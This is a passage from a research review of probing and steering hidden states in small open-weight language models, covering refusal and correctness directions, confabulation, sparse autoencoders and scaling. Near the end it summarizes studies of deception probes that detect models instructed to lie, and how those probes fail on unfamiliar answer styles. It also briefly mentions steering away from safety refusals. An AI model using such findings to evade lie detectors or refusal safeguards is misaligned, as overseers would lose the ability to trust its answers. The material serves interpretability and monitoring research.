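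Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using web search, regraded all 784 answers, and its labels matched the first judge's on 87%. It relabelled 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers. With these labels, the refusal probe's margin over the word-count baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the correctness probe's margin rose from 6.0 to 9.8. Kazei notes that both margins stay positive, but their order has reversed. The word-count baseline is easy to beat on correctness because it leaves out the difficulty group. Even so, the finding that refusals are much easier to read than correctness depends on who grades the answers.

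### The direction encodes an opening phrase

To find out what the refusal probe detects, Kazei converted its weights back into a direction in hidden-state space and passed that direction through the model's output layer, as the logit lens does with a hidden state. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including its Chinese equivalents, followed by "there". Since nearly all the refusals begin with "As of", the direction mainly encodes that opening, not a general sign that the model lacks a fact. The same method applied to the correctness direction at layer 18 gave mostly unrelated word fragments.

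The difference between the average refusal state and the average wrong-answer state is at 63 degrees to the probe's direction. Its top tokens mix "as" with words like "current" and "currently". The refusals all concern recent events, so the difference also reflects the topic of the questions.

### Pushing the model towards a refusal

The causal test added the refusal direction to the last prompt token's state after the final layer. The table gives the results for 30 questions of each kind, with the amount added shown as a multiple of the average state's length. Negative amounts move the state away from refusal.

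| Original answer | Result after the push | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 3% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 10% | 0% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Judged a refusal | 17% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Judged wrong | 77% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right | Judged right | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |
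| Right | Judged wrong | 7% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 30% | 33% |

With a push 0.9 times the length of the hidden state, 97% of the wrong answers began like refusals, but only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. For example, without a push, the model named Luis Llosa as the director of *Emilia Pérez*, a film by Jacques Audiard. With the push, it generated "As of 2024" and then named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong.

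Three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels had much less effect. At pushes of 0.3 and 0.9, they made at most 40% of the wrong answers open like refusals and at most 13% end as refusals. But at −1.2, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers, so the largest pushes can change answers through size alone.

Kazei then left the hidden state unchanged and forced the answer to start with "As". This produced refusals for 37% of the wrong answers, about the same rate as the push. Forcing "No" produced refusals for 27%. Kazei interprets the similar rates for "As" and the push as a sign that the push works entirely through the first token.

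That is true, but the position of the edit guarantees it. The state after the final layer feeds only the output layer. Later tokens attend to what earlier layers computed at that position, which the push doesn't change. With greedy decoding, a push that produces "As" must therefore lead to the same answer as forcing "As". The high rate of refusal openings is not very surprising either. As the push grows, the rescaled state approaches the direction, and we already know from the output layer that this direction favours "as".

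When the model is forced to start with an opening that normally leads to a refusal, it refuses only about a third of the time on questions it would otherwise answer wrongly, so something besides the first word helps determine whether it refuses.

Pushing away from refusal produced right answers to only 2 of the 30 refused questions at either strength, so the model probably could not readily answer most of them. Pushing towards refusal would be a poor way to correct errors, because at strength 0.9 it turned 30% of the right answers into wrong ones.

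The correctness direction was no better at repairing errors. Kazei added it at layer 18, where later layers could still process the change. At the largest push, whether positive or negative, 17% of wrong answers became right. Most of the changes came from the same five questions, where the right answer was probably already close to being the model's top choice.

### Steering before the last layer

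Moving the refusal test to an earlier layer would show whether a hidden state affects more than the first word. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) did this for Qwen3-4B in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of questions that differ in one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. Adding the average difference in hidden states between the two kinds of question made refusals more common, mainly in the middle layers, while random vectors had no effect. They left out the final layer and noted that earlier work avoided late layers because directions there may only reflect the output tokens.

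Their pairs also control the wording better than ConfabQA does. But a question about an invented title is unanswerable and also contains an unfamiliar name, so the direction could represent whether the name is unfamiliar. That would be a different cause from the recent dates that trigger Qwen3-1.7B's refusals.

### Different directions can have the same effect

Kazei also tested a feature from a sparse autoencoder and a direction optimised to produce refusal openings. These two directions and the probe's lay 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction by 0.3 times the state's length produced a refusal opening on 35% of 201 wrong answers, compared with 91% for the autoencoder feature and 100% for the optimised direction. The probe's direction was the best of the three at sorting answers but the least effective at changing them, which matches what Sadeghi and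 Becker found with other properties.

Refusals of harmful requests show a similar pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Two Refusals or One?* found an average cosine of only 0.049 between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for admitting ignorance. Yet Itai and colleagues could change one behaviour by shifting hidden states along the other's direction. When they subtracted the harmful-request direction, Qwen3-4B invented an actress for a character who doesn't exist.

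*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that steering along geometrically different refusal directions changed refusal rates in broadly similar ways. The wording of the refusals can still differ. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), models steered along the ignorance direction attributed their refusals to a lack of knowledge, while models steered along the safety direction cited possible harm. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can produce refusals, but not that it is the one the model normally uses.

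### A feature for refusing, but none found for confabulating

The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active for each hidden state. Kazei ranked the features by their link to refusals in three ways, and only feature 2191 was in the top eight in all three rankings. Its direction favours the token "as". It was active on all the refusals, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. Adding its direction, scaled to about half the hidden state's length, made all 30 test answers open like refusals.

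Other features were also linked to refusals. One that favours words like "Sorry" was active on 97% of refusals, although the model's refusals don't apologise. Strengthening it produced no opening apology in 60 attempts. Another, associated with hedging about the present moment, was active on 82% of refusals and only 12% of wrong answers. It is more selective than feature 2191, but nobody has tested its causal effect.

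The same search found no feature that marks confabulation. The strongest candidate responds to vocabulary about awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones, mainly because the model does badly on obscure Best Picture winners. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default, and that a confabulation is an ordinary attempt made without the necessary fact. The account for Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku is the reverse: familiar names suppress a tendency to refuse.

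The model never refused an older question, which is stronger evidence for this conclusion than the missing feature. The search could have missed such a feature because the autoencoder was trained on the base model, before instruction tuning, and reproduced only half the variance of the states. The search also covered only the last layer, where the state mostly reflects the next word, and a sign of missing knowledge may appear in an earlier layer. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a feature at layer 31 that distinguishes known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814. Steering that feature alone didn't make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

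Other studies have found signals linked to confabulation itself. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder report directions associated with invented facts about unknown entities, and steering along them changed the models' behaviour. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* covers models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and finds a direction that separates answerable mathematics and code prompts from impossible ones, yet the models often answer the impossible ones anyway. A model can therefore confabulate even when its hidden state contains a usable warning, at least for that kind of prompt.

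### Gemma and Llama behave differently

On ConfabQA, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B all answered 30% to 32% of the questions correctly, but for different reasons. Margins in the table are in percentage points over the best question-based baseline. Kazei took the PopQA and TriviaQA figures from balanced samples and did not calculate them for Gemma.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
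|---|---|---|---|
| Right, before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Right, after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Refused, of those not right after the cutoff | 37.4% | 55.2% | 97.5% |
| Refusal margin, ConfabQA | 7.4 | 16.3 | 2.2 |
| Correctness margin, ConfabQA | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Correctness margin, PopQA | 4.4 | – | 24.9 |
| Correctness margin, TriviaQA | 9.6 | – | 21.3 |

Gemma provides better causal evidence than Qwen because the push came at layer 19 of 26, so later layers processed the changed state. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's length turned 30% and 40% of Gemma's wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for two random directions. A push of about six times the state's length turned 87% into refusals, but an equally large push in the opposite direction also did so for 40%. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to questions about recent events, and its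 pushes were far longer than its states, so its results provide little evidence about whether the push's direction mattered.

Llama's correctness margins differ greatly between datasets. On ConfabQA it refuses nearly every question about recent events, so a classifier given only the question already predicts 91.8% of the outcomes. On PopQA the question is less predictive, and the hidden state adds 24.9 points. It adds only 5.8 points on PopQA for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size alone is unlikely to explain Llama's larger margin.

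Refusals could inflate that lead, because they count as failures under the correctness label and Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions. When Kazei removed the refusals, the lead fell only to 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. This is good evidence that Llama's probe detects more than refusals. The control may be incomplete, though, because all 12 of Llama's wrong answers about recent events began like refusals. If its wrong PopQA answers often begin the same way, the probe could still be detecting that opening.

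### Llama's probe transfers, partly by detecting refusals

Kazei next trained a correctness probe on each dataset and tested it unchanged on the other two. Within a dataset, Llama's probes beat the majority-class baseline by 18.9 points on average, and after transfer they still beat it by 15.2. Gemma's probes fell from 13.1 points above the baseline to 7.0 below it, and Qwen's fell from 8.7 above to 1.2 below. Kazei interprets this as a sign that Llama has a general correctness signal.

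This test still included the refusals, and they account for much of the result. On ConfabQA, Llama gave 240 right answers, 500 refusals and 44 wrong answers, so a classifier that detected only refusals would predict correctness with 94.4% accuracy. The probes trained on PopQA and TriviaQA scored 94.0% and 93.8%.

The one failed transfer fits this explanation too. On PopQA, Llama gives many wrong answers without refusing, so a perfect refusal detector would be right only about 76% of the time, below the majority class at 87.3%. The probe trained on ConfabQA scored 79.8%. But the probe trained on TriviaQA beat the majority class on PopQA, which a refusal detector couldn't do. Llama probably has some correctness signal that carries over, but the 15.2 points overstate it. Repeating the transfer test without refusals would give a better estimate.

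### Did post-training cause the difference?

Kazei suggests that Llama's stronger signal comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had Llama 3 write questions about passages from its own training data, then sampled its answers. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta trained the model to refuse. This training targets confabulation directly and could make the hidden states for known and unknown facts easier to separate.

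The explanation is plausible, but the difference between model families is less clear than it appears. Kazei writes that the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no equivalent. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) mentions training data that encourages "hedging, and refusals to minimize hallucinations", though it doesn't mention a procedure based on the model's own errors.

Llama 3.2 3B also has an unusual history. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) says that the company removed parts of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, then trained the smaller model to imitate the outputs of the original and of a 70-billion-parameter model. Either step could have affected the hidden states before post-training began.

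Results from Qwen3-4B can't show whether refusal training causes the correctness margin. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the same post-training method for the 1.7B and 4B models, in which both learn from larger Qwen models, so comparing them tests only the effect of size. Meta also published Llama 3.2 3B as it was before post-training, which allows a more direct test. If that version showed the same correctness margin, the refusal training couldn't be the cause.

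### What this explains about the wrong president

The study reasonably explains why Qwen3-1.7B didn't refuse the question about the 27th president. The model attempts older questions by default, and nothing in this one prompted an "As of" opening. But the study doesn't explain why the model answered Roosevelt. The model may never have learned that Taft was the 27th president, or it may have answered Roosevelt, the 26th, because he is better known. To find out, a researcher could test whether a probe ranks Taft above other presidents, or whether the model completes Taft's name when given its first token.

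The study also read the hidden state at only one position, before the model starts to answer. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest correctness signal in the answer itself, so the small correctness margins for Qwen3-1.7B apply only to that earlier position.

Some of the reference answers are unreliable. Kazei accepted 384 of them based on their sources and did not verify the other 400, which are all about recent events. A later automated check of those 400 flagged 22 wrong answers or false premises, 43 ambiguous questions and 63 groups of near-duplicates. Wrong reference answers affect the correctness results more than the refusal results, because they can't turn an answer into a refusal. Near-duplicates split between training and test data can raise the scores of both probes and baselines.

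The same 1.7-billion-parameter judge graded the answers from all three models. No person independently regraded Llama's answers, although the largest claim about correctness depends on them. Kazei, the sole author, used an AI assistant to write the analysis code and ran everything on one laptop. Kazei has released the code, questions and labels, and plans a corrected version of the dataset.

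## What limits the analysis of small open-weight models

The three models that Kazei tested are close in size, yet their probes gave very different results, so small size can't explain every weakness in such studies. Some limits come from size, others would be the same in any model, and at least one is milder in small models.

### Too few answers

The milder limit is the length of the hidden state, which has 2,048 numbers in Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B. A linear probe can fit even random labels when it has no more training answers than weights. With 4,098 answers, about twice the number of weights, a probe on the smaller model can still perfectly fit about half of all possible ways to label them. Probes on larger models need more answers to avoid this problem.

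The size of the test set matters equally for every model. Suppose a researcher holds out a fifth of ConfabQA's 784 questions, which is 157, and a probe gets 80% of them right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{157}} \approx 0.032$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 86%. A baseline at 77% is well inside it.

The probe and the baseline answer the same questions, so a fairer test counts only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. On 157 questions, a gain of 3 points is about five questions. If the probe alone is right on 15 and the baseline alone on 10, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 42% of the time. Even if the probe alone is right on five and the baseline alone on none, the probability is 6%, so no 3-point gain on 157 questions can pass the usual 5% threshold. If exactly one of them is right on 16% of questions, as in the first example,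 a study needs about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain.

A model's small size does limit the analysis by lowering its accuracy. If a small model answers only 10% of the 157 questions correctly, the researcher has 16 right answers to compare with 141 wrong ones. The AUROC of a useless probe then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.076, compared with 0.046 for equal groups. Even an unlimited supply of wrong answers would only lower the standard deviation from 0.076 to 0.072. The researcher needs more right answers, but the easier questions that would provide them may produce different kinds of error. On easy tasks, such as Sun and colleagues' sums, wrong answers are scarce instead.

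### An error signal that some models lack

Even with plenty of data, the same probe can work on one model and fail on another of similar size. Carmichael measured this in 26 models in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*. The measure uses the loss on each token of ordinary text, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It has four steps:

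1. Predict each token's loss from the model's confidence (the highest probability in its output) and the length of its hidden state.
2. Label the token 1 if its actual loss was higher than predicted, and 0 otherwise.
3. Train a linear probe on hidden states to predict these labels.
4. On new text, correlate the probe's ranking of the tokens with their ranking by loss, after removing what confidence and length predict from both.

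Carmichael calls the result observability. With a single control $z$, the correlation between a probe's score $x$ and the loss $y$ becomes

$$\rho = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and low confidence has a correlation of 0.7 with the loss and 0.6 with the probe's score. After controlling for confidence, the correlation between the probe's score and the loss is only $0.08/0.57 = 0.14$.

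In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the controls reduced the correlation by 44%, from 0.514 to 0.289. This was the smallest reduction among 14 models from six families, which averaged 60.3%. Most of what an ordinary probe detects about next-token loss is therefore also available from the model's confidence. Carmichael then added a stricter control, a small network that predicts the loss from the final layer. This removed about half of GPT-2's remaining signal.

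These controls suit a monitoring system, which already has the output probabilities. When the aim is to explain an error, they can remove real signal, because a missing fact may also lower the model's confidence.

The remaining signal varied sharply between models. Carmichael treats any score of 0.15 or lower as a collapse, because random and shuffled probes score near or below that level.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Observability |
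|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The Pythia models allow the cleanest comparison because they share their training data and most of their training method. The signal collapsed in both sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads, and in a second 1.4B model trained on deduplicated data (0.100). The other six sizes scored between 0.208 and 0.382. The 1.4B model scored 0.314 at step 1,000 but lost the signal later in training, while its predictions kept improving. It ended up predicting text better than the 1B model, which kept the signal.

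Architecture is a less certain cause than the paper's title suggests. Only two of the eight Pythia sizes have the collapsing shape, and no other size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the effect of layer count can't be separated from that of head count. Carmichael reports a p-value of 0.036 for the grouping, the lowest possible when choosing two sizes out of eight (1 in 28). This p-value is valid only if Carmichael chose the grouping before seeing the results. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and dimensions but opposite results, so training must matter too, as Carmichael accepts.

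Model size is a poor explanation for why the signal disappears in some models. Llama's signal disappears between 1 and 3 billion parameters, but Qwen2.5's stays between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5 to 32 billion. Too little probe training data can also make a signal seem to disappear. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the measured signal stayed near the floor until the probe had more than 450 training tokens per dimension, or about 400,000 in total. Probes with different random seeds agreed closely even below that level, so agreement between seeds doesn't show that there is enough data.

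Carmichael also tested whether such a probe, trained on Wikipedia text, catches errors that a confidence monitor misses. Each flagged 20% of cases on three question-answering datasets. In seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, the probe alone flagged 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors.

That may be little better than chance, because any two monitors that flag different cases will catch different errors. On ordinary text, GPT-2's probe alone caught 14.9% of the errors at this flag rate, while random flags would have caught 13.0%. Carmichael did not calculate the random rate for the question-answering datasets. On fluent false answers from TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

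Observability also measures next-token loss, not whether an answer is correct. A token can have a high loss just because the text was unpredictable, and the ordinary-text test counted any token with above-median loss as an error. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, is among the collapsed models, but its correctness margins in Kazei's tests on PopQA and TriviaQA were far larger than Qwen3-1.7B's. A low observability score is therefore a poor reason to exclude a model from a study of factual errors.

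### Truth directions in larger models

The idea that truth directions appear only in larger models goes back to Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements and plotted the hidden states along their two leading principal components. One test combined statements that one number is larger than another with statements that one is smaller:

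- In the 7-billion-parameter model, the states clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty".
- In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller".
- In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along a common direction.

The 13-billion-parameter model's opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements would make sense if it mainly encoded whether the first number was bigger, which makes a "larger" statement true and a "smaller" statement false. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract properties. But the 7-billion-parameter model could have had a truth direction outside the two components plotted, and later studies have trained useful correctness probes on many models of that size.

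*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extended CCS, the unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues, and applied it to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In models under 2 billion parameters, only 1.6% of layers separated the two classes of statement with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 28% of layers in larger models.

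This result is weak evidence about truth, because the two classes were harmful and safe statements, such as a stereotype about women and a claim that women are effective leaders. The small and large models also differed in more than size. The small models were older ones such as GPT-2 and DeBERTa, some of them trained to detect hate speech, while the large ones were Llama 3 and Gemma models.

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained the same kind of probe on more models, though for grammar rather than truth. It covered 25 models and used 67 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for Pythia-14M and at least 40.3% for every other model, reaching 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. The number of parameters was the best predictor of success.

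A truth direction doesn't require a large network. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer that formed one. In their artificial training text, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false, which helped it predict what came next. Small models can therefore form a truth direction when doing so helps them predict their training text, but their directions may be harder to find or cover fewer kinds of statement. A probe's failure on a model with a few hundred million parameters is weak evidence about models ten times larger.

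### Dictionaries for small models

Sparse autoencoders need a separate dictionary of features for each layer of each model, and training one is expensive for a small research group. Public collections cover many small models, but unevenly. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) was the first large set, for Gemma 2. The Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026). He, Wang and colleagues (2026) announced a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and in June 2026 they promised to release the weights within months.

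| Collection | Smaller models covered | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers | Base, plus some for instruction-tuned 9B |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B and 4B | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, Qwen3.5 2B and 9B, all layers | Base |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, and layers 0–8 of 8B | Instruction-tuned |

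*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses the instruction-tuned dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists public transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and four sizes of Qwen3. It also lists multi-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. None of these collections covers Llama 3.2 3B.

A dictionary leaves part of the hidden state unexplained even on the model it was made for. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B missed 23% of the variance with about 38 active features per state, and 19% with about 76. Reconstruction quality also varies by layer. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that replacing hidden states with their reconstructions did the most damage around layers 2 to 4.

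Most error studies use instruction-tuned models, while most public dictionaries were trained on base models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this mismatch in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. When they inserted a base dictionary into the chat version of Mistral-7B, the model's average loss on ordinary text was 1.80, compared with 1.78 for a dictionary trained on the chat model. But the base dictionary explained only 61% of the variance, compared with 69% for the chat dictionary. Transfer also worked for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model but failed for the first-generation 2-billion-parameter Gemma, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

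In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in newer models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Applying a base model's dictionary to the chat model and chat text raised the unexplained variance by 7–8%, except in Qwen2.5, where it changed little. They suggest that Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

Averages like these don't show how well a dictionary reconstructs the one direction a study needs, which can also depend on the dictionary's training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that training a dictionary on chat data helped it reconstruct the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model.

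Researchers disagree about whether chat training creates new features. Galichin and colleagues argue that it mostly changes when existing features become active. In Gemma 2 2B, they rebuilt a refusal direction from 64 features of a base dictionary. Its cosine with the true direction was only 0.51, but removing it stopped refusals of harmful requests about as well as removing the true direction did. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found some features in the same model that seem to exist only in the chat version. A base dictionary, such as the one Kazei used, may have no entry for these.

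Adapting or training a dictionary can take relatively little data. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned their Mistral dictionary on 5 million tokens, and it matched one trained on 800 million. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries trained from scratch for Qwen3-8B recovered 98.4% of the model's performance with 5 million tokens and 98.9% with 500 million. The paper also reports that dictionaries that work equally well may not contain the same features, so an explanation that relies on one feature should be checked with a second dictionary.

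Errors can be studied in a model that has no sparse autoencoder dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* compared ordinary residual stream probes with dictionary features for detecting whether questions were answerable, using Gemma 2. The probes did better on the kind of data used for training, and the dictionary features gave inconsistent results on other kinds.

### From a small model to a frontier model

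Most language model users rely on frontier models, the most capable of their time, whose weights are usually secret. Whether results from small models apply to frontier models depends partly on how similar their hidden states are.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, give the best evidence for similarity. They fitted a linear map from the hidden states of a smaller model to those of a larger one:

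$$h_{\text{large}} \approx A\,h_{\text{small}} + b$$

Probes and steering vectors moved to the larger model with this map worked well, and starting from a transferred dictionary cut the compute needed to train a new one by up to half. But fitting the map requires hidden states from both models, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Two models with similar hidden states may also make mistakes for different reasons.

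The causes of error change with model size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that very small models mostly lack the facts, while frontier models mostly fail to recall them. A study of a 1-billion-parameter model may therefore reveal little about a frontier model's factual errors. Effects can also change between neighbouring sizes. Using Yuan and colleagues' probe to choose solutions helped their 3-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt their 7-billion-parameter one. Xun could not reliably steer Pythia models of any size tested.

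Running one test on several sizes of the same model is the most direct way to check for a trend. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) did this with four Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions under instructions either to be honest or to give false answers. A probe that read the last token of each answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every size.

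The probe's AUROC fell when the models answered in unfamiliar styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, and for the largest model it was no better than chance. This decline was due mostly to narrow training data rather than model size. When Kumar added four styles to the training data and tested on four others, the AUROC rose to 0.979 at 4 billion parameters and 0.983 at 27 billion.

These probes may detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The model gave the right answer in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" cases, and in the two sizes tested for this, the probe scored those cases as highly as real falsehoods. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) also found near-perfect lie detection, with an AUROC above 0.98 at every size and a slight rise in Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. Scores this close to the maximum can't show much about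 the effect of scale.

| Test | Parameters | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar probes, share of datasets | 14M–14B | Rises from 13% to 94% |
| Observability, Qwen2.5 | 0.5B–32B | Stays at 0.21–0.28 |
| Observability, Llama | 1B–8B | Falls from 0.29 to 0.09 |
| Deception probe, familiar style | 1B–27B | Stays near 1.00 |
| Deception probe, new styles | 1B–27B | Down to chance level at 27B |
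| Deception probe, new styles after varied training | 4B and 27B | 0.98 at both |

The results show no single trend, and none of these tests measures whether a model's own factual answers are correct. Researchers therefore can't use a small model's probe score, best layer or mix of errors to estimate those of a frontier model.

Findings about methods should carry over better to larger models. If a probe on a small model gets a perfect score by detecting which benchmark a question came from, a probe on a larger model could do the same, and researchers should test for it. Experiments on a small model can also show that something is possible, such as a model answering wrongly when its hidden states favour the right answer. The company that holds a frontier model's weights would have to measure how often this happens in that model.

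### What a small-model study should report

No common standard exists, but the problems above and in earlier sections suggest a minimum:

1. **The model.** Give the exact version, whether it is base or instruction-tuned, the prompt format, and the decoding settings.
2. **The counts.** Give the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and refusals in each dataset, next to the length of the hidden state.
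3. **The labels.** Describe the grader and its agreement with a person on a sample of answers from each model.
4. **The choices.** List every layer and read position tried, and say which data decided between them.
5. **The baselines.** Report the probe alone, the best baseline without hidden states, and the two combined. The baselines should include question text and output confidence.
6. **The uncertainty.** Give an interval for the margin over the baseline, calculated on the same questions and by resampling whole questions. Carmichael also repeats each main result with seven random seeds and tests several models with shuffled labels, which is cheap for linear probes.
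7. **The amount of data.** Plot the score against the number of training answers. If it is still rising, a low score may only mean that the probe needs more of them.
8. **Right and wrong answers to the same question.** Report the within-question AUROC and how many questions it covers.
9. **Interventions.** Give the size of each edit relative to the hidden state, the effect of several random edits of equal size, and the damage to unrelated text.
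10. **Dictionaries.** Name the model and text used for training, and report how well the dictionary rebuilds the states and directions in the study.
11. **Other models.** Repeat the main test on another size from the same family and on a model from a different family, and publish the results even if they disagree.
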